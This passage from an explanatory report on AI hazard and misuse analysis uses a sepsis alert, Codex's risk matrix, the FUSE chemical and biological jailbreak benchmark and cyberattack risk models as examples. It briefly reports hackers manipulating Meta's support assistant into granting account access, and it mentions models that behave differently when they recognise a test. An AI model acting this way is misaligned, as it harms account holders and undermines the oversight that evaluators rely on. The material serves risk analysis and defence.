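A different label, for type of risk, gives a rough idea of scale, with 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%) put under "Malicious actors and misuse". The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, which also relies on a language model for its labels, classes about half of reported incidents as intentionally caused. Neither figure measures how many incidents involve misuse as the term is used here. An app built to make fake nude pictures, for example, does deliberate harm when customers use it as its maker intended, and a manager who ranks nurses by their alerts misuses a system without malice.

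The records are most valuable as a source of scenarios. In April 2026, for example, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. A bank with a similar assistant should ask whether a caller could persuade the assistant to change the details of someone else's account. To find such cases, analysts should search for any system that does the same job, not just the product they are assessing.

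Counts of incidents are a poor guide to how common a misuse is. The databases depend on media coverage, so they overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries and miss what journalists do not report. Journalists will cover a deepfake of a politician but not a nurse who waited because there was no alert. Emotional dependence is also hard to find because the study groups it with other kinds of over-reliance, such as a driver's excessive trust in a car. The records for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malice and misuse do not name the company behind the system, so an analyst cannot tell which safeguards the system had.

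The study mainly aimed to compare incidents with what companies tell their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues could examine a company's filings with the US financial regulator from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. In half of these cases, the company had never mentioned that type of risk. The figure was 42% for fraud and manipulation, even though fraud is a well-known risk. Most of these cases involved a user or an outsider misusing the system, and the losses usually fell on the victims rather than the company.

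The companies may have studied these risks thoroughly without mentioning them in their investor filings, which cover what could cost shareholders money. A mention doesn't show that a company analysed a risk either, because the study counts sentences as general as "AI algorithms may be flawed". Someone judging a provider's misuse analysis should ask for its hazard log rather than rely on its filings.

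### Where to stop looking

People can misuse a system in endless ways, so the analysts need grounds for leaving some of them out. There are four good ones:

- The scenario leads to none of the hazards in the log, even in the worst case, and does not reveal a hazard that the log should include.
- The system adds nothing, because the same person could do the same harm just as easily without it.
- Another entry already covers the scenario, with the same hazard and the same possible mitigations. The analysts then merge the two.
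- Nobody who knows the work finds the behaviour believable, and incident records contain nothing like it.

The last of these depends most on opinion, so the analysts should use it sparingly for anything that could kill someone. They should also ask people outside the team, who may know of habits the team has never seen.

Analysts should not leave out a scenario just because the manual forbids the behaviour, since a ban is often a sign that somebody expected it. Nor should they leave it out because the user would be to blame, since the patient could still be harmed. Deliberate misuse can also belong in the log, because European law can treat it as foreseeable. Unlikely scenarios should normally stay in too, and analysts can give them a low rating later.

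The analysts can end the search as a whole when a newcomer finds few if any new scenarios. To test this, they can ask someone new to write ten scenarios and count how many are already in the log. They can reasonably stop if the log contains nine, but should continue if it contains only five, the number expected from the proportion in the drone exercise. The test overstates how complete the log is if the newcomer has the same training and habits as the team, so another software engineer is a poor choice for a team of software engineers.

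The analysts record what they leave out and why, so that a later reviewer can check the decision. The entry can be short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An intruder changes a patient's readings in the hospital's records so that staff treat the patient for sepsis. |
| Decision | Left out of this log and passed to the team responsible for the security of the records |
| Reason | The alert adds almost nothing. Someone who can change the records could do the same harm more directly, for instance by altering a prescription. |
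| Who decided, and when | The lead analyst and the head of records security, 3 December 2026 |
| Reopen if | The alert starts to order tests or treatment without a doctor's decision. |

The last line is the most important to get right, because the reason for leaving this scenario out holds only while a doctor decides whether to treat the patient after an alert. If the supplier later offers an update that orders antibiotics automatically, whoever reviews the update will find this entry and know to reconsider the scenario.

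## What capability evaluations add and what they miss

The hazard log for the sepsis alert now contains five hazards and several kinds of misuse, but the analysts don't know how often the model misses a patient with sepsis. They can find out from a capability evaluation, in which a tester gives the model tasks and scores the results. For a sepsis model, the tasks are usually past hospital records, and the score depends on how well the alerts match the patients who turned out to have sepsis. For a general-purpose model, the tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or requests for dangerous advice.

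Capability evaluation measures what a system can do, while hazard analysis examines how its use could lead to harm. A capability score, however precise it looks, is therefore not in itself a finding about safety.

| | Capability evaluation | Hazard and misuse analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well can the model do this task? | How could people come to harm when this system is in use? |
| What it examines | The model, sometimes with tools | The model, software, people, procedures and organisation |
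| Conditions | Chosen tasks, the same for every model | A particular setting, including its busy nights and missing readings |
| Output | A score or an error rate | Hazards, their causes and the scenarios that lead to them |
| Decision it supports | Which model to choose, or whether a model is capable enough to need safeguards | What to change in the system, and what to test afterwards |

The safety of a hospital ward depends on how its staff work as well as on how good its model is. A ward can be safe with a mediocre model if nurses examine every patient every two hours, but even an excellent model leaves the ward dangerous when no doctor answers the phone.

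### Two versions of the sepsis alert

Suppose the supplier offers the hospital two versions of its model. The figures here are invented. Of 10,000 patients admitted, 200 have sepsis. Version A has a *sensitivity* of 80%, which means it gives an alert for 80% of patients with sepsis. Its *specificity* is 90%, which means it gives no alert for 90% of patients without sepsis. Version B has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

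| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| True alerts | 160 | 180 |
| False alerts | 980 | 1,960 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 8% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on in time | 60% | 40% |
| Timely responses to sepsis | 96 | 72 |

The versions have the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. But a buyer who worries most about missed patients would choose B, which misses 20 while A misses 40.

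B looks worse once the calculation includes the staff. It gives 2,140 alerts in all, nearly twice as many as A. A smaller share of them are true, so staff act in time on only 40% of B's alerts, compared with 60% of A's. A leads to 160 × 0.6 = 96 timely responses, and B to 180 × 0.4 = 72.

B also takes up more of the nurses' time. If they act on false alerts as often as on true ones, and each false alert takes five minutes to check, they spend 49 hours checking A's false alerts and 65 hours checking B's. That time matters for H3, the hazard that staff are busy with alerts while a more urgent patient waits.

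The result depends on the response rates. If staff acted in time on 60% of alerts from either version, B would lead to 108 timely responses and would be the better choice. B does better than A once staff act in time on more than 53% of its alerts. More alerts may plausibly lower the response rate, since many of the medical trainees in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. But a test on past records cannot measure this drop, because the staff in those records never saw the new alerts. To measure it, the hospital would have to try both versions on a few wards.

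A nurse or doctor would have noticed some of the 96 patients who received timely responses even without an alert, so the alerts helped fewer than 96 patients. The calculation does not show how many fewer.

### What hospitals found with a real model

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the original Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated promptly, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

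The researchers also calculated the model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan team found 0.63, whereas the developer, Epic Systems, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Analysts should therefore check what the tester counted as a case, and when the case began, before they enter an accuracy figure in a log.

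A correct alert can be useless if it comes too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model in two county emergency departments and found a median lead time of zero minutes. One reason may be that the model relies on signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis, such as blood cultures and antibiotics. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) points out that patients get these only once they show symptoms.

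Epic released a revised model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. It outperformed the original at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

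To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
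| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many more cases, because the model reaches the same sensitivity at Michigan only with a threshold of 14. Alerts can also be less reliable at a site with a higher AUC. MetroHealth has a higher AUC than Oregon, but a flagged patient at Oregon is more likely to have sepsis, partly because sepsis is more common there.

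The last row of the table is the most useful for hazard analysis. In the first hour of care, the model gives reliable scores only if a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of the model's accuracy, but a hazard log has to include them because the model has no reliable score for them.

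The test also did not count sepsis that nobody treated because, like many studies, it classified a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. If both the model and the staff missed a patient's sepsis throughout, the test would classify the patient as not having sepsis and count the missing alert as correct. This is the worst case of H1, the hazard that a patient with sepsis goes untreated for too long, yet it would slightly improve the model's score.

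### How muting alerts changes the result

Most alerts from the revised model are false, so Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeated ones. They point out that this reduces the number of alerts but cannot make them more accurate. Another study suggests that silencing can also hide important alerts.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the revised model's scores for 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They first used the common method, which counts each stay once. It takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

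This method makes the model look better than it is in two ways. If a patient has a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alert does not count against the model. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues then made two more calculations with the same model, patients and scores. In the first, they checked the score every hour and recorded whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. In the second, they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, and the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and muting then suppresses the alert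 they need.

Other hospitals may do better, since Tuttle and colleagues studied one regional health system and used a version of the model that was not tuned to local patients. Without muting, the AUC for individual predictions over a twelve-hour window was 0.75 to 0.85 at the four sites Wong and colleagues studied. The result of 0.53 also does not prove that muted alerts are useless on a ward, because a nurse who saw an alert three hours ago may still be watching the patient closely. But a hospital that plans to mute alerts should treat muting as a change to the system and look for the hazards it creates. In STPA terms, muting is a control action that becomes unsafe when a patient's condition worsens after a false alert.

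### Whether alerts change what staff achieve

An accurate alert helps patients only if somebody acts on it. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, a randomised trial published in 2025, tested whether staff did. Four children's emergency departments began using a machine-learning alert one after another. The alert identified children who were not yet in shock but were at high risk of it. The researchers measured how many children received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of staff suspecting sepsis.

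The figure was 39.0% of 979 visits with the alert and 38.9% of 352 visits without it. But staff described the alert as valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial. A hospital relying on a staff survey would have concluded that the alert was working.

The alert could still have had an effect that the trial didn't detect. After adjustment, the odds of timely treatment with the alert were 1.07 times those without it, but the plausible range ran from 0.61 to 1.88, which is compatible with a real benefit or a real harm. The trial also timed treatment only from when staff suspected sepsis, so this measure would not show whether the alert made them suspect it sooner. But earlier suspicion should have led to fewer cases of shock, and the researchers found no difference there either.

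Some other alerts have helped. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital where an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In another randomised study, with 598 emergency patients, the hospital combined an alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital.

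A different kind of alert, for deteriorating patients, prompted a short meeting between a nurse and a physician. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the need to escalate care fell by 10.4 percentage points among patients close to the alert threshold. For TREWS, the Johns Hopkins alert, the review of septic shock mentioned above reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. However, response times were not randomized, so the patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways.

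Because these studies cover different patients, models and hospitals, they cannot prove that the pharmacist or the meeting caused the difference in results. They do suggest asking, for any alert, who has to do what when it appears and who else finds out if they don't.

### What test results add to the hazard log

Test results help analysts find causes they had overlooked and estimate how often known causes occur. The table below shows how they could use the results for version A of the sepsis alert. The third and fourth rows assume that the supplier has broken down its results by ethnic group and that the model, like Epic's, needs a blood count.

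| Test result | Entry in the log | What the analysts still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses 40 of 200 patients with sepsis. | H1 (sepsis goes untreated too long) and M1 (no alert taken as reassurance) | How often nurses notice these patients without an alert |
| It gives 980 false alerts in 10,000 admissions. | H3 (alerts keep staff from a more urgent patient) | How long each one takes, and whether they come when the ward is busiest |
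| It catches fewer cases in one ethnic group. | H4 (one group waits longer for treatment) | Whether patients in that group do wait longer |
| Its scores are unreliable until a blood count is available. | A new cause of H1 | What the ward screen shows until then |

To estimate harm from each result, an analyst also needs a fact about the ward. If nurses notice half of the 40 missed patients in time, 20 remain at risk. If the lack of an alert reassures nurses and they notice only a quarter, 30 remain at risk. An analyst who enters "20% missed" as the likelihood of harm mistakenly treats the rate of one cause as the rate of the hazard.

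The table has no row for H5, the hazard that people not involved in a patient's care can see the risk score, or for the manager who ranks nurses by how quickly they accept alerts. No accuracy test could reveal either problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* similarly found that, at frontier AI companies, systems-level methods revealed organisational gaps that model tests do not show.

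### The argument that a model is too weak to do harm

For deliberate misuse, a capability evaluation can sometimes do more than inform an entry in the log. It can support an argument that the model is not capable enough to help anyone cause a particular harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out this "inability" argument for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It has five steps:

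1. The developer works out who might use the model to cause severe harm, how they would do it and what the model would have to contribute.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause that harm, compared with existing tools.
3. It chooses *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and which a model with the dangerous capability should be able to do.
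4. It gets the best performance it can out of the model, for instance through extra training, better prompts or more computing time. This is called *elicitation*, and the effort should match what a motivated attacker would make.
5. If the model still does badly, the developer concludes that it lacks the capability and that extra safeguards against this harm are unnecessary.

If the model does well, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work.

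The argument that a model is safe because it is weak makes sense only where the harm depends on the model being good at something. A language model that cannot answer chemistry questions, for example, is little use to a poisoner. But a sepsis model that cannot detect sepsis is dangerous because of that weakness, so its supplier can never use this argument.

The argument can also fail where it does apply, often because the proxy task is poor. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps an amateur build a biological weapon, so a tester might use a multiple-choice exam on the underlying science instead. A model could do badly in the exam and still help an amateur in ways the exam does not cover, such as by finding mistakes in a plan. Setting the threshold may be as hard as finding a good proxy. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability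 to cause severe harm, and note that someone must define "meaningfully" before anyone can design a test.

A more direct test is a human uplift trial, in which people attempt a difficult task with help from an AI system. Like the trials of sepsis alerts, it measures what people achieve with the model, not what the model can do alone. Shah and colleagues consider such trials most useful when other proxy tasks leave it unclear how much the model would help an attacker. But the developer still has to choose a safe substitute for the real task.

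Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Shah and colleagues cite work in which researchers improved a model's results on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. There is always some further way to improve a model's performance, and they say that how much effort is enough remains an open question.

The conclusion can also become false after the test. A customer may connect the model to tools that the testers did not use, the developer may upgrade it, or someone may find a better way to prompt it. Developers therefore leave a safety buffer by acting at a score below the one that would indicate danger, which gives them time to prepare safeguards. An analyst who closes a log entry because the model lacks the capability should record the model version, tools and elicitation methods used in the test, and reopen the entry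 if any of them changes.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so testers may find the change in behaviour harder to notice in newer models.

Inability arguments are most convincing when a model fails easy versions of the task despite serious efforts to help it succeed, and weak when its score is just under the threshold. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues cited early evidence that existing models did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a developer cannot rely on that finding for a new model.

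### Knowledge, defence and harm

Even a model with dangerous knowledge may refuse to share it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, therefore measured three things separately in 12 commercial language models, using questions about chemical and biological dangers:

- *Knowledge* is how well the model answers 3,773 multiple-choice questions.
- *Defence* is how well it holds out in 298 scenarios, in each of which an automated attacker presses it for dangerous help over five rounds.
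- *Harm* is how usable the content is when the model does answer 200 open questions. Jin and colleagues report it together with the share of questions that get no such answer.

The three measures ranked the models in only weakly to moderately similar orders, though they would agree closely if they measured the same thing. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the correlation was 0.557 between knowledge and defence, 0.469 between knowledge and harm, and 0.326 between defence and harm. With only 12 models, these figures are very uncertain. The correlation between defence and harm could plausibly lie anywhere from -0.283 to 0.782, so the study cannot show that the three measures are independent.

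Comparing individual models makes it clearer why one score is not enough. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge, but Claude scored 89.9 out of 100 for defence and DeepSeek scored 60.2.

Much of that difference may come from software around the model. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 67.8% of its turns, which suggests that a separate filter was dropping the replies. FUSE counts an empty reply as a successful defence. In scenarios where at least one reply got through, Claude scored 72.8, which narrows its lead over DeepSeek to about 13 points. A company that uses the model through a service without the filter should not rely on the score of 89.9. Analysts need to know which parts of the surrounding system were switched on during a test, even when the test seems to measure only the model.

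Jin and colleagues also combine how often a model complies with how severe the results are:

Expected harm = share of questions answered × average severity of the answers

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question with an average severity of 69.6 out of 100, so its expected harm was 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 89.5% of the questions with an average severity of 77.1, so its expected harm was 69.0. The totals are nearly equal, but an attacker who can ask the same question ten times has more to gain from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because its answers are more dangerous when it doesn't refuse. The log should therefore include the answer rate and average severity as well as their product.

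The scores are better for ranking models than for judging how dangerous each one is. An AI model assigned them, and on a sample of the same material its scores averaged 23.8 points higher than those of three human experts for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. The knowledge test also shows the problem with proxy tasks, because only 304 of its 3,773 questions concerned a specific hazard and the rest covered general science.

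Jin and colleagues state that realised harm depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filtering of the output, as well as on dangerous capability. Their imagined attacker has no laboratory, and they did not test any physical steps. In a misuse case, FUSE helps the analyst assess what the model adds. The analyst still has to work out how the attacker would get materials, avoid detection and carry out the attack, and which of these steps is hardest.

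### Whether to begin with capability

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use of it, as a hospital nearly can for a sepsis alert. Some people see this as a reason to start by evaluating the model's capabilities, because one capability can matter to thousands of uses. If a model cannot write working attack software, for example, its developer doesn't have to consider every criminal who might ask for it. OpenAI's analysis of Codex, a model that writes computer code, began with a capability evaluation.

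Shah and colleagues give another reason to evaluate capabilities. Safeguards can restrict beneficial uses and slow development, so it makes sense to check first whether a model is capable enough to need them.

A developer cannot list every capability and has to choose which ones to test. In the procedure that Shah and colleagues describe, that choice is based on threat modelling, so some analysis of misuse has to come before the capability evaluation. A developer who skips this analysis will probably test whatever existing benchmarks cover.

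Many harms also require no unusual capability. The group running a job fraud needs fluent, polite messages, which any modern assistant can write. The harm to the widower who stops answering his phone requires only an assistant that is pleasant to talk to. A capability threshold would not separate these uses from ordinary ones, because ordinary customers buy the product for the same abilities.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They leave out harm that an AI system causes by mistake because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of it. They also say that establishing safety from misuse and mistakes requires looking at the wider context in which people use the system. Their approach therefore depends on somebody doing a hazard analysis of each product.

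The developer of a general-purpose model can sensibly test early for a particular skill if it is the one an attacker lacks for one of a few catastrophic misuses. A company building a product for a known purpose should start by analysing the system and use test results to fill gaps in its log. If a hospital buys a general assistant to summarise patients' notes, the developer's tests on biological weapons will not help the hospital find out how often a summary leaves out an allergy, or whether the doctor reading it would notice.

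## Rating risks and deciding which are acceptable

The hazard log for the sepsis alert now lists more problems than a hospital can work on at once. The analysts therefore rate each one by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and the hospital's management decides which risks it can accept. The ratings depend on evidence about the system, but accepting a risk also requires a judgement about who will be in danger and for whose benefit.

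### OpenAI's ratings for Codex

Many analysts rate risks with a *risk matrix*, a table with severity along one side and probability along the other. OpenAI used one for its code-writing model Codex. Codex is now only of historical interest, but the published analysis lets a reader follow a hazard all the way from its trigger to a decision. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, define four classes of severity, which in shortened form are:

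- Catastrophic (1): death, permanent total disability or irreversible damage to the environment
- Critical (2): permanent partial disability, harm that may put several people in hospital, or serious errors that affect many people
- Major (3): injury to a few people, or serious errors that affect a few
- Minor (4): injury or error with no long-term harm

They combine these with five levels of probability, from frequent (A) to improbable (E).

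| | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
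| 4: Minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. If a risk is undesirable, upper management decides whether to accept it.

One of the hazards concerns Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | When a program already contains a bug, Codex adds more bugs. |
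| Trigger | A programmer who is improving a program with Copilot enters code with a bug in it. |
| Effect | The finished program is vulnerable, which endangers its users' security and privacy. |
| Rating before controls | 2B, unacceptable |
| Controls | Tools that scan code for flaws, training that blocks malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits |
| Rating after controls | 2C, undesirable |
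| Checks on the controls | Red teaming, in which testers attack the system, and evaluation by people |

The controls leave the severity unchanged and lower the probability from "probable" to "occasional". This changes the risk from one that OpenAI had to fix at once to one that its management could accept. But the lower probability was an assumption. Khlaaf and colleagues call the size of each control's effect an open question and say that someone still has to evaluate the controls to find the new rating. OpenAI could have tested the controls by giving programmers the same faulty code with and without them and counting the flaws in their finished programs.

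Khlaaf and colleagues also publish no figures for their probability levels. They adapted the levels from a US military standard, which gives example figures. A probable event (level B) has a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 over the life of an item, and an occasional event (level C) has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. On those figures, a move from B to C could mean that the probability fell almost a hundredfold or hardly at all.

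Khlaaf and colleagues rated another hazard, that Codex would help hostile groups build weapons systems, as 1E because the model could not yet write such complex code. They expected limits on customers' use to reduce the rating to 3E, but this did not change the decision, because both ratings are "acceptable with review". They do not explain why limiting use would make a weapon less deadly.

### The case against risk matrices

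According to *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. The Codex matrix, for example, classes both one death and a million deaths as catastrophic.

A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from an older version of the military standard, comparing a one-ounce fuel leak that happens five times an hour with a ten-pound leak that happens once a week. The small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week (5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces), but the matrix ranks the weekly leak as worse. Cox found that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is common.

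People also find matrices hard to use. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to communicate risk, found that members of the public who used one got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. They were also biased towards measures that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The Codex matrix gives managers a similar incentive, because moving a risk from 2B to 2C changes the decision but moving it from 2C to 2D does not, however many people that would protect. People also tend to choose the middle of a scale, which JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, lists among the known flaws of matrices.

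Defenders of risk matrices reply that critics often judge ones that are badly designed or used without any other information. A matrix is quick to fill in, keeps a meeting on track and lets a manager see twenty risks at once. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people. Matrices were not always better than plain text, but people understood them better when the labels made clear that the steps on a scale were unequal.

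Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, rejects another common defence of matrices, that nobody has the data for anything more exact, because the judgements that go into a matrix have all the weaknesses of other subjective estimates. Anyone who chooses "occasional" has estimated a frequency, even if they never write it down. A matrix that gives a frequency for each level is good enough for sorting a long log into problems for this week and problems for next year, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two expensive mitigations.

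### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 rate a hazard without estimating how often the software will fail. This is an advantage when the software is new and nobody knows its failure rate. They rate three other things:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are life-threatening or fatal.
- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. It runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
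- Controllability is whether the people involved could still avoid harm. It is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

Together, these three ratings give a safety level from A to D, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the part. As a shortcut, engineers can add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality control.

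Suppose lane-keeping software could steer a car towards oncoming traffic. The severity is S3 and the exposure is E4. If almost every driver would steer back in time, controllability is C1 and the total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or level B. If many would not, controllability is C3 and the total is 10, or level D. The developer's workload therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how drivers would react.

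Whether a person can control a failure is hard to judge when they are supervising an AI system. Someone steering a car is already watching the road, but a supervisor must first notice that something is wrong, then work out what it is and take over. A supervisor who has watched the software steer well for months may be looking at a phone. Better software can therefore make each remaining failure harder to control, because the supervisor is paying less attention.

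The radiologists in the X-ray experiment would count as C2 when they worked alone. When the AI wrongly reported nothing, they missed more than a fifth of abnormalities and would count as C3, so an analyst who had tested them without the AI would have chosen too favourable a class. For the sepsis alert, the analysts should judge controllability by watching nurses on shifts with normal staffing. The nurses should have used the alert for some weeks and should not know when the model will miss a patient.

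### Estimating deliberate misuse in numbers

To estimate how often deliberate misuse will succeed, analysts can divide an attack into steps and estimate each one separately. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 100 times a year. They have to reach a victim, win the victim's trust, obtain a payment and keep the money, and each step has a 50% chance of success:

100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 successful frauds a year

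Now suppose an AI assistant raises the chance of winning a victim's trust to 80%:

100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 successful frauds a year

The assistant adds almost four frauds a year, or 60%. The 50% figures are guesses, so a forecast of "10 frauds a year" would be far too precise. If the chance of each original step could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the number of frauds without AI could be as low as 100 × 0.3⁴ = 0.8 or as high as 100 × 0.7⁴ = 24.

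Analysts can estimate how much a change would raise or lower the number of frauds more reliably than they can forecast the number itself. Raising the chance of success at one step from 50% to 80% multiplies the number of frauds by 1.6, whatever the chances at the other steps. In the same way, if banks halve the criminals' chance of keeping the money, they halve the number of successful frauds. An analyst can therefore work out which defence prevents more fraud without knowing whether there will be one fraud or 24.

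Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer if attempts that succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the others. Suppose skilled groups make 50 of the 100 attempts and succeed at each step 70% of the time, while unskilled groups make the other 50 and succeed 30% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but the total is 50 × 0.7⁴ + 50 × 0.3⁴ = 12.4 frauds, almost twice the original 6.25.

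*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current models of AI risk ignore such connections between quantities. It says this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is often good at others. Adding the connections is laborious, since a risk model with five quantities has 10 pairs to consider and one with ten has 45.

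### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has applied the same approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), multiplies four quantities for each kind of attack: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It calculates the chance of success from the separate steps of the attack. The product of the four quantities is the expected damage per year in dollars.

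The researchers based their estimates for a world without useful AI on past incidents and on reports by governments and security companies, and had experts review them. Estimating what AI adds was harder. The researchers asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and those nine covered only one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight kinds of attack, a language model supplied the estimates by playing five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

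In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. None of the four quantities was the main cause in every case. The expected damage fell in the other two cases, and Murray and colleagues suspect this was partly because the language model's ranges were narrower than the original estimates and left out rare but very large losses.

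The uncertainty is large. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts' estimates of the total increase were much higher than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as high. One expert, apparently overlooking the starting figure, gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the value without AI. The risk model's assumptions that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve both push the estimates up.

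Another weakness is that the benchmarks go out of date. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models already solved about 93% of its tasks. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show how much more dangerous the next model is.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which would be impossible if everyone just wrote "high risk". Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that very detailed models give a false sense of accuracy. Nobody can check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against real cases. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the possible defences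 in the same order, even if their totals differ. Such agreement is a better sign that a model is useful than the precision of its figures.

### Four ways to decide what is acceptable

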